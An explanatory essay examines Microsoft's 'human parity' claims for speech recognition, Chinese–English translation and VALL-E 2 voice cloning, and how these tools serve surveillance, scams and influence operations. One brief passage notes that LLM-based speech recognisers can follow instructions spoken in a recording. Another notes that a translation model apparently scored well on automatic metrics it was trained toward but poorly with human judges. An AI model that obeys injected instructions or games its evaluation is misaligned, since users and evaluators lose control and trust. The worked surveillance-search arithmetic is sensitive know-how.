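Accents were a serious problem for commercial products. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using clips matched by the speaker's age and gender. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, at 27% and 15%. Even 15% is more than twice the error rate in the parity claim, although the recordings were different and the product may not have been the same as the research system.

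The averages also don't show how often the systems did very badly. For 23% of the clips of Black speakers, the systems on average got more than half the words wrong, compared with 1.6% of the clips of white speakers. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues attributed it to the part of the software that interprets sounds, rather than to unfamiliar words or grammar.

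Recognisers have improved a great deal since then. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, tested 12 publicly downloadable models on 129 hours of role-played customer service calls in 14 accents. The average error rate was 10.1% for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 7.1% for speakers of General American English, and the best model's rates were 7.2% and 5.0%. The ratio between the two groups' error rates was about 1.4, down from 1.8 in the 2020 study, but the comparison is rough because the recordings were different and each group had only 10 to 14 speakers. Singaporean, Chinese and Scottish accents were harder, with average error rates of 14% to 15%. Beck and colleagues did not measure how well a second group of people would have transcribed the calls, so these results cannot show whether any model has reached human parity on them.

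How an operator prepares the audio can matter more than the accent. Most of these models need short clips. Whisper Large v3 got 10.7% of words wrong when people had cut the calls into separate utterances, and 42.9% when software cut them every 30 seconds. The best model's error rate hardly changed between the two methods.

A speech recogniser has outperformed ordinary listeners in background noise, the first item in Microsoft's list. De Oliveira and colleagues added noise to recordings of read sentences and asked 20 volunteers to transcribe them, with as many replays as they liked. The volunteers got 85.6% of the words right, while Parakeet, a small recogniser from Nvidia, got 95.0%. The volunteers were not professional transcribers, and the sentences were largely unrelated, which probably deprived them of useful context. Distant microphones remain harder, judging by *REMORA* (2026), which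 describes a voice-operated memory assistant. In its tests, a mild echo was as harmful as substantial added noise.

Software has not matched people in every recent comparison. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) checked automatic transcripts of American radio against human ones and found an error rate of 5.14%. Two people who transcribed the same clips differed on 2.57% of words. The researchers call this gap modest, but the software differed from a person twice as often as another person did.

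Modern recognisers also transcribe words nobody said, a kind of error that hardly featured in 2016. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare the output of seven leading recognisers with recordings of companies' earnings calls and mark any text that matched nothing in the audio. All seven recognisers produced such text, in 21% to 44% of the clips. These rates are not typical, because Barański and colleagues chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed. But some of this text appeared in transcripts with an error rate of only about 6%, which would pass for professional work.

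More than half of the inventions were stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay". Others changed the meaning, and for most of the recognisers, a language model grading the inventions rated over a quarter of them as severe. Microsoft's human transcribers in 2016 tended to leave out a word they were unsure of rather than add something the speaker hadn't said. Word error rate counts an omitted word and an invented word equally. According to *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026), recognisers built on large language models can also translate speech they should transcribe, follow instructions spoken in the recording, or drop long stretches of speech.

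### Why a rough transcript is enough for surveillance

Transcription is useful for harm only to someone who already has recordings, whereas synthetic speech can help a fraudster who has only a phone. Mass eavesdropping requires access to calls, storage, a way to find the interesting ones, and people to act on them. Speech recognition helps find the interesting calls. Finding them used to be a severe bottleneck because people had to listen to the calls themselves. This limited the US National Security Agency (NSA) to "a tiny percentage of the total traffic", according to an investigation by the news site The Intercept, quoted in Common Dreams (2015).

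The NSA could search calls for keywords twelve years before Microsoft's parity claim, according to documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked to journalists. The Intercept's article, which ZNetwork republished, says the agency introduced a tool called RHINEHART in 2004 that let analysts search large numbers of calls. According to a memo quoted in Security Affairs' *RHINEHART, VoiceRT, how NSA converted spoken words into text*, the tool checked incoming calls against lists of words and could also search months of old ones. By 2009 the NSA had a second tool, VoiceRT, which it first used in Baghdad and designed to index a million recordings a day.

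In the mid-2000s, the best research systems still got about 15% of words wrong on Switchboard, according to Xiong, Wu and colleagues. The NSA's error rates were probably higher, because it was working with many languages and with callers who were not research volunteers. Thomas Drake, a former NSA executive, acknowledged that the transcripts were imperfect but told The Intercept, "I can search against it," as Engadget (2015) reported. A danger assessment that waited for recognisers to match professional transcribers would have come more than a decade too late.

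Search tolerates errors partly because people repeat themselves. If a recogniser catches a given word with probability *p* each time, and a caller says it *k* times, then

chance of finding the call = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A recogniser that misses a word 40% of the time will still find 94% of the calls in which someone says it three times, if the misses are independent. Often they are not. A system will probably get a name wrong every time if the name is not in its vocabulary, and a person who does not know the name may do the same. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers wrote "Bensi" for "Bentsy" seven times, and IBM's best transcriber wrote "Benji" ten times.

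An operator can reduce this problem by searching more than the final transcript. Recognisers generate many possible versions of each utterance before choosing one. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues kept the 500 most likely versions of each utterance from one part of their system, and found that the most accurate of these had an error rate of only 2.7% on Switchboard. Searching all the candidates can find a word that the recogniser narrowly rejected, but it will also produce more false alarms. The NSA did something similar when it stored a phonetic version of calls alongside the rough transcripts.

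The largest benefit is not having to listen to everything. Suppose an agency has recorded a million calls, 100 of which mention a planned meeting. A poor recogniser flags 60 of the 100, along with 1,000 irrelevant calls. An analyst who checks 100 calls a day would finish the flagged ones in 11 working days, but the full set would take 10,000. Eleven days spent on calls picked at random would probably turn up none of the 100. A much better recogniser might find 95 of them, but the poor one already provides most of the uplift. Babel, a programme that the US intelligence agencies' research arm announced in 2011, similarly aimed to provide "effective search capability for analysts" in any human language (The Intercept, 2015).

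The same example shows the risk to everyone else, since about 94% of the flagged calls are irrelevant. An analyst can discard these by listening to the recordings, but may not if they trust the transcripts. Invented text adds to the risk, and OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper can insert violent rhetoric that no one said, as the Associated Press noted in a story carried by MarketBeat.

### What the evidence of surveillance covers

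The Snowden documents show that the NSA built these tools and suggest that it often used them on calls in Iraq, Afghanistan and Mexico. According to Democracy Now!, the documents do not make clear how extensively it transcribed the calls of US citizens. When a reporter asked Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' chief lawyer, how the law limited such use, he would not confirm that the techniques existed. Jennifer Granick, a civil liberties lawyer then at Stanford, raised the possibility that the government could store and search all American calls, but cautioned that this "may not be what they are doing right now", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text*.

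An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the military uses Microsoft's cloud service Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls and audio messages collected through mass surveillance. According to the version of the story in Fortune (2025), the officer used Azure to search the text, for instance to find people giving each other directions. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure at a rate described as "a million calls an hour". Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025) lists the reported uses, including choosing bombing targets, blackmail and detention.

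In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported. In September, it ended the unit's access to some services and told Israeli officials that storing surveillance data broke its terms of service, according to Davies and Abraham (2025) in *Israel/OPT*.

The storage of the calls is well supported, since Microsoft itself acted on it. The evidence for transcription is thinner, consisting of the officer's account and company data, reviewed by the Associated Press, that showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools but did not specify which AI models were used. It would be an inference to say that Unit 8200 transcribed the whole archive or that a machine transcript led to a particular air strike. Any direct link to the Switchboard system would also be an inference, even though Microsoft both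 made the parity claim and sold the cloud service.

These cases involve states with privileged access to telephone networks, but the software is now available to others. Parakeet v3, which is free to download and small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, had an average error rate of 9.2% across the 14 accents that Beck and colleagues tested. That is well below the error rate of the best research systems on Switchboard when the NSA introduced RHINEHART. A small police force, an employer or an abusive partner could use it to search a collection of recordings at almost no cost. This is also an inference from what the software can do, and most of them have no large collection to search.

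## Translation: the Chinese to English news claim of 2018

In March 2018, three years after its ImageNet result, Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), which reported that the company's system produced translations "at human parity when compared to professional human translations". Hassan and colleagues defined parity precisely and released all their ratings. By the end of August, two other groups had used that data to argue that the claim was wrong.

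### The test

A sentence can have many good translations that share few words, so counting wrong words, as is done in speech recognition, does not work well for translation. Hassan and colleagues instead paid bilingual crowd workers to rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately an English translation conveyed the meaning of the Chinese sentence shown beside it. The workers saw single sentences in random order. Some of the translations were deliberately garbled to catch workers who were not paying attention.

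The best system averaged 69.0. A professional translation that Microsoft had commissioned for the test averaged 68.5, and Google Translate 54.1. The English version that came with the test set, also by human translators, averaged 62.1, so the system easily beat one set of human translations and tied with another. Hassan and colleagues said that the result did not mean the system was free of errors, and that it might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

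### Why a missing difference does not show equality

Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the system's scores and the human translators' scores. Small tests often miss real differences, so a mediocre system could meet this criterion if its developer tested it on only ten sentences.

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, calculated it for this kind of comparison. Suppose the machine's translation gets the higher score 44% of the time, when equal quality would give 50%. A test has a 19% chance of detecting that gap with 55 items, 47% with 165, and 82% with 385.

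Microsoft reported at least 1,827 ratings per system, but Graham and colleagues found that the workers had rated only 181 different sentences, about nine times each. Nine ratings are enough to score one sentence reliably, but they don't show how the system would do on others. With 181 sentences, the test had a roughly even chance of missing a gap the size of the one in the example.

Microsoft's own data contain weak evidence of such a gap. Hassan and colleagues repeated the test on three fresh sets of sentences, and the human translation scored higher than the best system each time, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. No single lead was statistically significant, so each counted as another tie, but all three favoured the human translators.

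An equivalence test would have been harder to pass. If the largest acceptable gap is one point, a system that leads by 0.5 points with a margin of error of 3 points fails, because the human translator might still be 2.5 points better. A small laboratory trial that finds no significant benefit from AI help would also fail such a test, because the true benefit might still be larger than the acceptable limit.

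### Chinese text that began as English

The test set came from the annual evaluation run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). To save money, the organisers had used the same articles for both directions of translation. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that only 1,001 of the 2,001 sentences were originally Chinese. The other 1,000 were English sentences that people had translated into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back.

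Translated text tends to be simpler and more conventional than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine. Toral and colleagues found that the vocabulary of the original Chinese was 13% more varied. When Graham and colleagues split Microsoft's ratings by original language, the tie came apart:

| Original language | Sentences rated | Human translation | Microsoft's best system |
|---|---|---|---|
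| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

The human translator did better on text originally written in Chinese, and the machine did better on text that had been translated into Chinese from English. Neither half is large enough to be conclusive, but the first is closer to actual use, because people who need Chinese news in English are rarely translating articles first written in English.

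Toral and colleagues then had five people rank the translations of 503 sentences, shown in their original order with the neighbouring Chinese sentences visible. For sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation ranked significantly higher. For the rest, the machine translation ranked slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

The human translations had problems too. One English article offered "a front-row seat to the stunning architecture of the Los Angeles Central Library". When the Chinese version was translated back into English, Microsoft's human translator wrote "Take a look of the astounding architecture", while Microsoft's system produced "A sneak peek at the stunning architecture". Toral and colleagues suspected that the translator was inexperienced or had edited machine output. Matching a human baseline that contains mistakes like this is less of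 an achievement than the word "professional" suggests.

### Errors that only a document reveals

Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, and the crowd workers judged each one separately, so neither could take account of what came before. An invented news item shows what this can hide:

> Dr Chen Yu opened the Lotus Clinic in 2009, after her mother fell ill. He still sees patients there every morning. The Water Lily Clinic will close in May.

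Each sentence is good English. Chinese often leaves out the pronoun, so even a rater with the Chinese text of the second sentence could not tell that "he" should be "she". "Water Lily" is a reasonable translation of the clinic's name to a rater who has not seen "Lotus" two sentences earlier. All three sentences could get full marks, yet a reader of the whole item would think that a man works at the clinic and that a different clinic is closing.

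In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) found inconsistent translations in the output of Microsoft's system. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator used the name "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the system's output used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

Professional translators chose between the human and machine versions, sometimes for a single sentence and sometimes for a whole article. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When judging the accuracy of whole articles, they preferred the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%, which was a significant difference. When they judged only the quality of the English, without seeing the Chinese, they preferred the human version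 for both single sentences and whole articles.

One significant result and one non-significant result do not by themselves prove that context made the difference. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that chance would produce a shift this large about 1% of the time. But this calculation treats every judgement as independent, even though only a handful of translators made them.

### Who judges, and against which translation

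Two professional translators and three language technology researchers who spoke both languages ranked translations for Toral and colleagues. The professionals saw a much wider gap between the human and machine versions than the researchers did, and the gap was not statistically significant in the researchers' rankings. The professionals also agreed with each other more, though not by much in absolute terms (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.13 for the researchers).

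Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, combined the two groups' work and added a count of errors. A bilingual researcher read 150 sentences in context, without knowing who or what had translated them. The machine's version had at least one error in 118 sentences, compared with 81 for the human version that Microsoft had used. Only 12 of the machine's sentences had an error the researcher attributed purely to missing context. Most of its extra errors were wrong words, wrong names and jumbled word order. Raters can in principle spot these in a single sentence, though a full article may make them easier to notice.

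Counts like these depend heavily on how strict the reader is. Microsoft's researchers had checked 500 of the same system's sentences and found wrong words in 7.6%, while the bilingual researcher found wrong words in 57%. Easier sentences in Microsoft's sample may explain some of this difference, but the difference is far larger than the gap between the system and the human translator.

Läubli and colleagues also bought a second professional translation, from a company that edited it heavily to make the English read well. The editing removed content, and this version left out part of the meaning in 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine and 22 for the first human translation. Even when shown whole articles, professional raters no longer saw a significant difference in accuracy between the human and machine translations. With this second translation as the baseline, the machine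 would have reached parity on accuracy because the human translation was less accurate than the first.

The paper recommends professional translators as raters, whole documents instead of sentences, separate ratings for accuracy and fluency, human translations without heavy editing, and texts first written in the language being translated. WMT had already switched to such texts in 2019 and had begun to show raters the surrounding text. Under the new rules, an English to Czech system that had beaten the human translation in WMT's 2018 evaluation was rated significantly worse than human translation.

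Graham and colleagues also objected to the critics' two 2018 re-examinations, because both relied on a few raters who often disagreed and neither included a calculation of statistical power. They therefore ran the comparison again with 131 crowd workers, using only original Chinese articles and about 900 different sentences, which the workers rated in context. The human translation scored 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference. Workers also gave each whole document a single rating. The human translation led again, by 78.9 to 76.0, but with only about 110 documents the lead was not significant, so it would have counted as human parity under Microsoft's definition.

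### Where machine translation stands now

The critics were right about the 2018 system, but machines have since done well on much stricter tests. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation that used professional annotators, whole documents, texts originally written in the source language, and a selection method that favoured difficult texts. Professional human translations were available for 15 language pairs and were in the top group for only six. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, matched or beat the human translation in ten.

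The table gives average ratings out of 100 for some of the languages. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the annotators differed between rows.

| From English into | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

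In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini ranked first, significantly ahead of the human translation. Yet Kocmi and colleagues describe the translations into Maasai as largely unusable, and systems often wrote in Swahili instead. A developer could truthfully announce better-than-human translation into Maasai even if the output was of little use to Maasai speakers. Systems also tended to produce standard written Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic.

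The evaluation did not include Chinese to English, so there is no direct follow-up to the 2018 result. In English to Chinese, ten systems scored above the human translation, the best of them with 88.4 against 82.1.

These results also have weaknesses. One annotator rated all the English to Czech translations, much as a single annotator produced the ImageNet figure. For English to Chinese, annotators' scores for the same translations had a correlation of only 0.23. The human translators were professionals, but nobody checked their work as thoroughly as a publisher or a court would. The best systems probably now match or beat ordinary professional work between many widely used languages, but these results provide little evidence about smaller languages.

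Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but fell well behind the best systems when people judged the translations, possibly because its developers had trained it with similar automatic scores. This matters because many papers report no human evaluation. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, found none in 55 of the 82 translation papers they reviewed from 2025 conferences.

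*North Small Translate* (2026), which presents a translation model from Cohere, describes the older WMT24++ benchmark as mostly "solved" by the best systems and much easier than the 2026 test. The 2026 human evaluation included more than 102,000 annotated items from 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

The human baseline is changing, however. In the 2026 evaluation, the reference translations are machine translations that people have corrected or that software has selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that compared machine translations with ones people had corrected and ones people had written from scratch. The corrected translations had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while those written from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge may just prefer text that stays close to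 the original's structure, a question its developers leave to the human evaluation. But if the baseline is a person correcting a machine, a claim of "human parity" no longer compares machines with people working alone.

### Translation in fraud

Translation comes up regularly in the threat reports AI developers publish about accounts they have banned. In February 2025, OpenAI described a romance and investment scam, apparently run from Cambodia, whose operators used ChatGPT to translate and write messages in Japanese, Chinese and English. In June 2025, it described another network, also probably Cambodian, that sent fake job offers in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. The messages promised high pay for trivial work such as liking social media posts, and the scammers later asked their targets for money.

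OpenAI did not measure how good the translations were. Few scam operations could hire fluent speakers of all six languages, and machine translation is generally weaker in those with little training data, such as Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. The scammers used it anyway, which suggests that cost and the number of languages mattered more to them than matching a professional translator.

Suppose a scam centre has 20 workers who each chat with 25 targets and exchange 1,000 words a day with each one. If a professional translator manages 2,500 words a day, the centre would need 200 translators to handle the 500,000 words, and its targets would wait hours for a reply. A language model could translate the messages almost instantly for a few dollars.

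Scammers have had free online translation for many years, though, so a new system's uplift should be measured against those tools rather than against a human translator. In Microsoft's 2018 test, the new system scored about 15 points higher than Google Translate. That is a real improvement, but a much smaller change for a scammer than going from no translation to instant translation.

Poor English may not have been a handicap in some kinds of fraud. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that an implausible scam email can be useful to the sender because it puts off sceptical people, who would otherwise waste the scammer's time. This makes sense when a person has to write every reply. If software writes them, the scammer can answer sceptics too, and more convincing language becomes useful.

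Quality matters in some schemes. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote technology jobs at American companies, in violation of sanctions. Some apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. Their English had to satisfy a manager day after day, a higher standard than a text message has to meet. But colleagues often expect a remote worker abroad to make some mistakes, so even this scheme didn't depend on matching a professional translator. The same report describes a chatbot on Telegram, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that helped romance scammers write emotionally convincing messages. This help went beyond translation, and a test of accuracy on news articles would not measure it.

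### Translation in influence operations

Covert influence operations use fake accounts or websites to spread political messages while hiding who is behind them. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five such operations. The Russian operation known as Doppelganger used OpenAI's models to translate and edit articles in English and French and to write comments in five European languages. An Iranian operation also used the models to write and translate articles for its website.

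According to OpenAI, the models let these groups produce more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. But none of the five seemed to gain a meaningfully larger audience as a result. Their main problem was getting real people to read the material, and better translation does little to solve that. Some operators also carelessly published the models' refusal messages.

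A later operation used AI for distribution as well. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake social media personas for political clients. Claude wrote comments in each persona's language and decided when the persona should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though no post went viral. Anthropic did not report whether the personas changed anyone's opinion.

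All of this evidence comes from accounts that the companies caught, and none of it shows how the same groups would have done with older tools. Groups can also run a model on their own computers, which leaves no account for a developer to ban or report on. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 88.1 for Czech to German in WMT's 2025 evaluation, compared with 82.8 for the human translation.

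## Voice cloning: the VALL-E 2 claim of 2024

Microsoft's VALL-E 2 system can read any text aloud in a stranger's voice, working from a recording of about three seconds. In June 2024, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *VALL-E 2* that it was the first system of its kind to reach human parity. They also warned that it could be used to impersonate people, and Microsoft did not release it. By then, reports of fraud with cloned voices went back five years, and anyone could buy a voice cloning service for $5 a month.

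### How VALL-E 2 copies a voice

Software first compresses the voice sample into a sequence of numerical codes. VALL-E 2 works much like a language model but predicts the next piece of sound instead of the next word. It learned to do this from about 50,000 hours of audiobooks read by some 7,000 people. It takes the coded sample, a transcript of it and a new text, and continues the sequence as if the same person had gone on reading. A decoder then turns the codes back into sound. A few seconds of the target's voice are enough because nobody has to train the model on it.

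The original VALL-E was less stable than VALL-E 2, and under some settings it produced endless silence. VALL-E 2 checks whether the audio code it has just picked appears too often among the last few codes. If so, it picks again at random from its full range of predictions.

### Three measures of parity

Chen and colleagues defined parity as beating real recordings of the same speakers on three measures. For intelligibility, they transcribed each clip with a speech recogniser and calculated the word error rate. For naturalness, raters compared the clip with a real recording on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). For similarity, raters scored from 1 to 5 how much the clip sounded like the person in the sample. They also scored real recordings for similarity, by comparing the sample with another recording of the same person.

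The raters were 20 native speakers of American English, recruited online. They judged clips of 40 speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and 60 from VCTK, in which people with a wide range of accents read sentences aloud. The VCTK figures below are for three-second samples.

| Measure | LibriSpeech, real | LibriSpeech, VALL-E 2 | VCTK, real | VCTK, VALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
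| Words wrong | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Naturalness | 0 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.21 |
| Similarity | 4.13 | 4.61 | 4.47 | 4.42 |

On LibriSpeech, VALL-E 2 scored better than real speech on all three measures, but only narrowly on the first two. On VCTK it scored better only on naturalness. Its word error rate fell to zero when software chose the best of five attempts, but its similarity score was still slightly below that of real speech. A faster version matched real speech on similarity but had a word error rate of 1.5%. Neither version strictly met the paper's definition of parity on VCTK. The shortfall in similarity is well within the margin of error, but that does not establish equality, as was also true of Microsoft's translation claim.

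When raters had a longer, ten-second sample to compare with, real recordings scored 4.74 for similarity and VALL-E 2 scored 3.95. Raters may notice a mismatch more easily when they have heard more of the real voice. Chen and colleagues suggest that very long samples also cause the model to make more errors.

The VALL-E 2 paper notes that its human parity claim rests solely on the LibriSpeech and VCTK datasets. Both consist of people reading aloud, so neither shows how well the system would imitate someone chatting, shouting or crying.

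### How a copy can score higher than the original

Speech generated by VALL-E 2 may resemble the sample more closely than the speaker's own next sentence does. People vary their delivery from one sentence to the next, especially when they read dialogue in an audiobook, while VALL-E 2 continues from the sample and copies its emotion and background sound.

An automatic measure of voice similarity gave the opposite result. On a scale from −1 to 1, it gave real LibriSpeech recordings 0.779 and VALL-E 2's clips 0.643. Part of the gap comes from compression, since real recordings scored only 0.715 after the researchers encoded and decoded them. The rest presumably reflects differences in the voice that the raters did not notice or did not mind.

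Cloned speech can also be clearer than the original. Slator reported that Patti Adank and Han Wang compared ten people's voices with clones made by ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, and found the clones up to 13.4% easier to understand in background noise. Researchers do not yet know why, according to AIP Publishing's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026).

*The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examined a different weakness of naturalness ratings by asking 135 listeners whether each clip was a person or a machine. StyleTTS2, a free system whose developers had reported better naturalness ratings than real speech, passed as human 61% of the time on the same collection of recordings, compared with 78% for real speech. Another free system, XTTS, got higher quality ratings than real recordings of voice actors but passed as human only 42% of the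 time.

The real recordings were also an easy standard to match. Listeners judged real LibriSpeech clips to be human only 71% of the time, possibly because of poor recording conditions and flat reading. Varadhan and colleagues could not include VALL-E 2 because Microsoft had not released it, so its score on this test is unknown.

### The decision not to release it

Chen and colleagues described VALL-E 2 as "purely a research project" and wrote that Microsoft had no plans to put it in a product or widen access. They listed two risks, impersonating a specific person and fooling software that identifies people by voice. They wrote that a version for real-world use should check that speakers had approved the use of their voices and should include a tool for detecting synthetic speech. Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* presented the system as "too dangerous to release".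 Microsoft was clearly concerned about impersonation but wrote nothing that strong.

In March 2026 the automated news site gentic.news reported in *Microsoft Open-Sources VALL-E 2* (2026) that Microsoft had released the code and trained model for anyone to download. The report appears to be wrong. It is labeled "AI-Generated" and gives figures that do not match the paper, including a word error rate of 2.3%. At the end of July 2026, Microsoft's project page, *VALL-E Family*, still stated that the company had no plans to expand access to the public.

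Microsoft now sells voice cloning, using a different model. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) announced a system that copies a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio and described the result as "indistinguishable from recordings of the same voice". Listeners preferred the model in 45.5% of 2,222 comparisons and the real recording in 44%, and the rest were ties. Customers need Microsoft's approval to clone a voice and must upload a recorded statement of consent from the speaker, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026).

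Releasing VALL-E 2 could have made voice fraud easier, even though fraudsters could already buy convincing clones from other companies. In tests by Varadhan and colleagues, clones from two commercial services passed as human about 70% of the time, as often as real recordings did, while clones from free systems passed only 31% to 50% of the time. A commercial provider can demand consent and close accounts, which is impossible with a downloaded model. Withholding VALL-E 2 may therefore have kept the best clones behind such checks for longer, though there is no evidence of how much fraud this prevented.

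### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs to clone 220 people and tested the clones on 604 listeners. One group of 304 heard pairs of clips and judged whether both had the same speaker. Nobody told them that some voices were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

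The other 300 listeners knew that some clips were synthetic and had to say which. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned the voices of 40 speakers from VCTK, one of the two speech collections in Microsoft's test. They used ElevenLabs and about four minutes of speech per speaker. In two experiments with 50 listeners each, listeners judged the clones to be human about as often as the real voices.

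The largest recent study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller, 2026), covers 138 systems of varying quality and uses 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people. The table shows each study's results converted to the same measure.

| Study | Listeners | Synthetic clips judged human | Real clips judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first experiment | 50 | 58% | 62% |
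| Lavan and colleagues, second experiment | 50 | 70% | 72% |
| Varadhan and colleagues, ElevenLabs only | At least 30 | 70% | 71% |
| Müller, all systems | 1,768 | 29% | 64% |

ElevenLabs made the clones in the first four rows, yet the share that passed as human ranges from 39% to 70%. Barrington and colleagues gave the software much less speech to copy and included unscripted answers, which are harder to fake. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from all their clips, including the real ones, which took away some signs of a human speaker.

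The human baseline also depends on what else listeners hear. Lavan and colleagues found that people judged the same real recordings to be human 81% of the time when the other clips were generic AI voices, but 62% of the time when the other clips were voice clones. A developer could therefore reach parity partly by choosing a test that makes listeners more likely to doubt real voices.

Müller found signs that listeners had grown more suspicious over time. Compared with a 2021 study, accuracy on synthetic speech had hardly changed (73% then, 71% now), but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 73% to 64%. Someone who has learned to distrust voices may hang up on a relative who really needs help, and a parity claim cannot measure that harm.

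Few studies use the kind of speech that criminals use. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) asked 22 people to tell AI voices from human ones in 16 short openings of scam calls, such as a warning from a bank, and they got only 37.5% right. A score that far below chance probably reflects the particular voices, since the study used only two human readers and two AI voices. The AI voices were also generic, so the result does not show how well a clone of a particular person's voice would fool listeners.

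### Fraud before and after the claim

In the first widely reported case, in 2019, a caller who sounded like the chief executive of a German parent company persuaded its British energy subsidiary to transfer $243,000, according to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026). The same survey describes a 2020 fraud in which a cloned voice and forged emails convinced a bank manager to approve 17 transfers worth $35 million. In 2024, criminals used a faked video call to obtain $25 million from a multinational company.

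These accounts are second-hand, and some details have changed in the retelling. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), for example, places the energy company in the United Arab Emirates. Victims also can't tell whether a voice they recognise came from software or a skilled mimic. But if the accounts are broadly right, voice cloning was good enough for large frauds at least four years before Microsoft declared parity.

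The best-documented case is political. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, paid a magician $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs. The US communications regulator fined Kramer $6 million, and the telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. New Hampshire also charged him with two dozen crimes, including voter suppression, but a jury acquitted him in 2025. Nobody has established how many people stayed home because of the call.

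Impersonation can hurt people even when no money is involved. In Maryland, a faked recording appeared to capture a school principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. The school system put him on leave, and police provided protection at his home after he and his family received threats, according to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026).

### What a listening test leaves out

Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool outside the laboratory, because a listener in a study only has to judge the voice, while someone who gets a call claiming their daughter has been kidnapped is frightened and distracted. A poor phone line also helps the scammer, since it hides small flaws in the voice and offers an explanation for the ones that remain.

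Noticing that something is wrong may not protect people either. Bhatti and colleagues cite research on telephone scams in which people complied even though they had said they were suspicious. A test that counts correct answers would classify these people as safe.

Live conversation makes cloning harder in some ways. VALL-E 2 reads text aloud, so a fraudster would have to type each reply or connect the system to a chatbot, and the delays could expose the fraud. Unscripted speech is also harder to imitate. In a small follow-up by Barrington and colleagues with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% on scripted clips and 77% on unscripted ones. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions.

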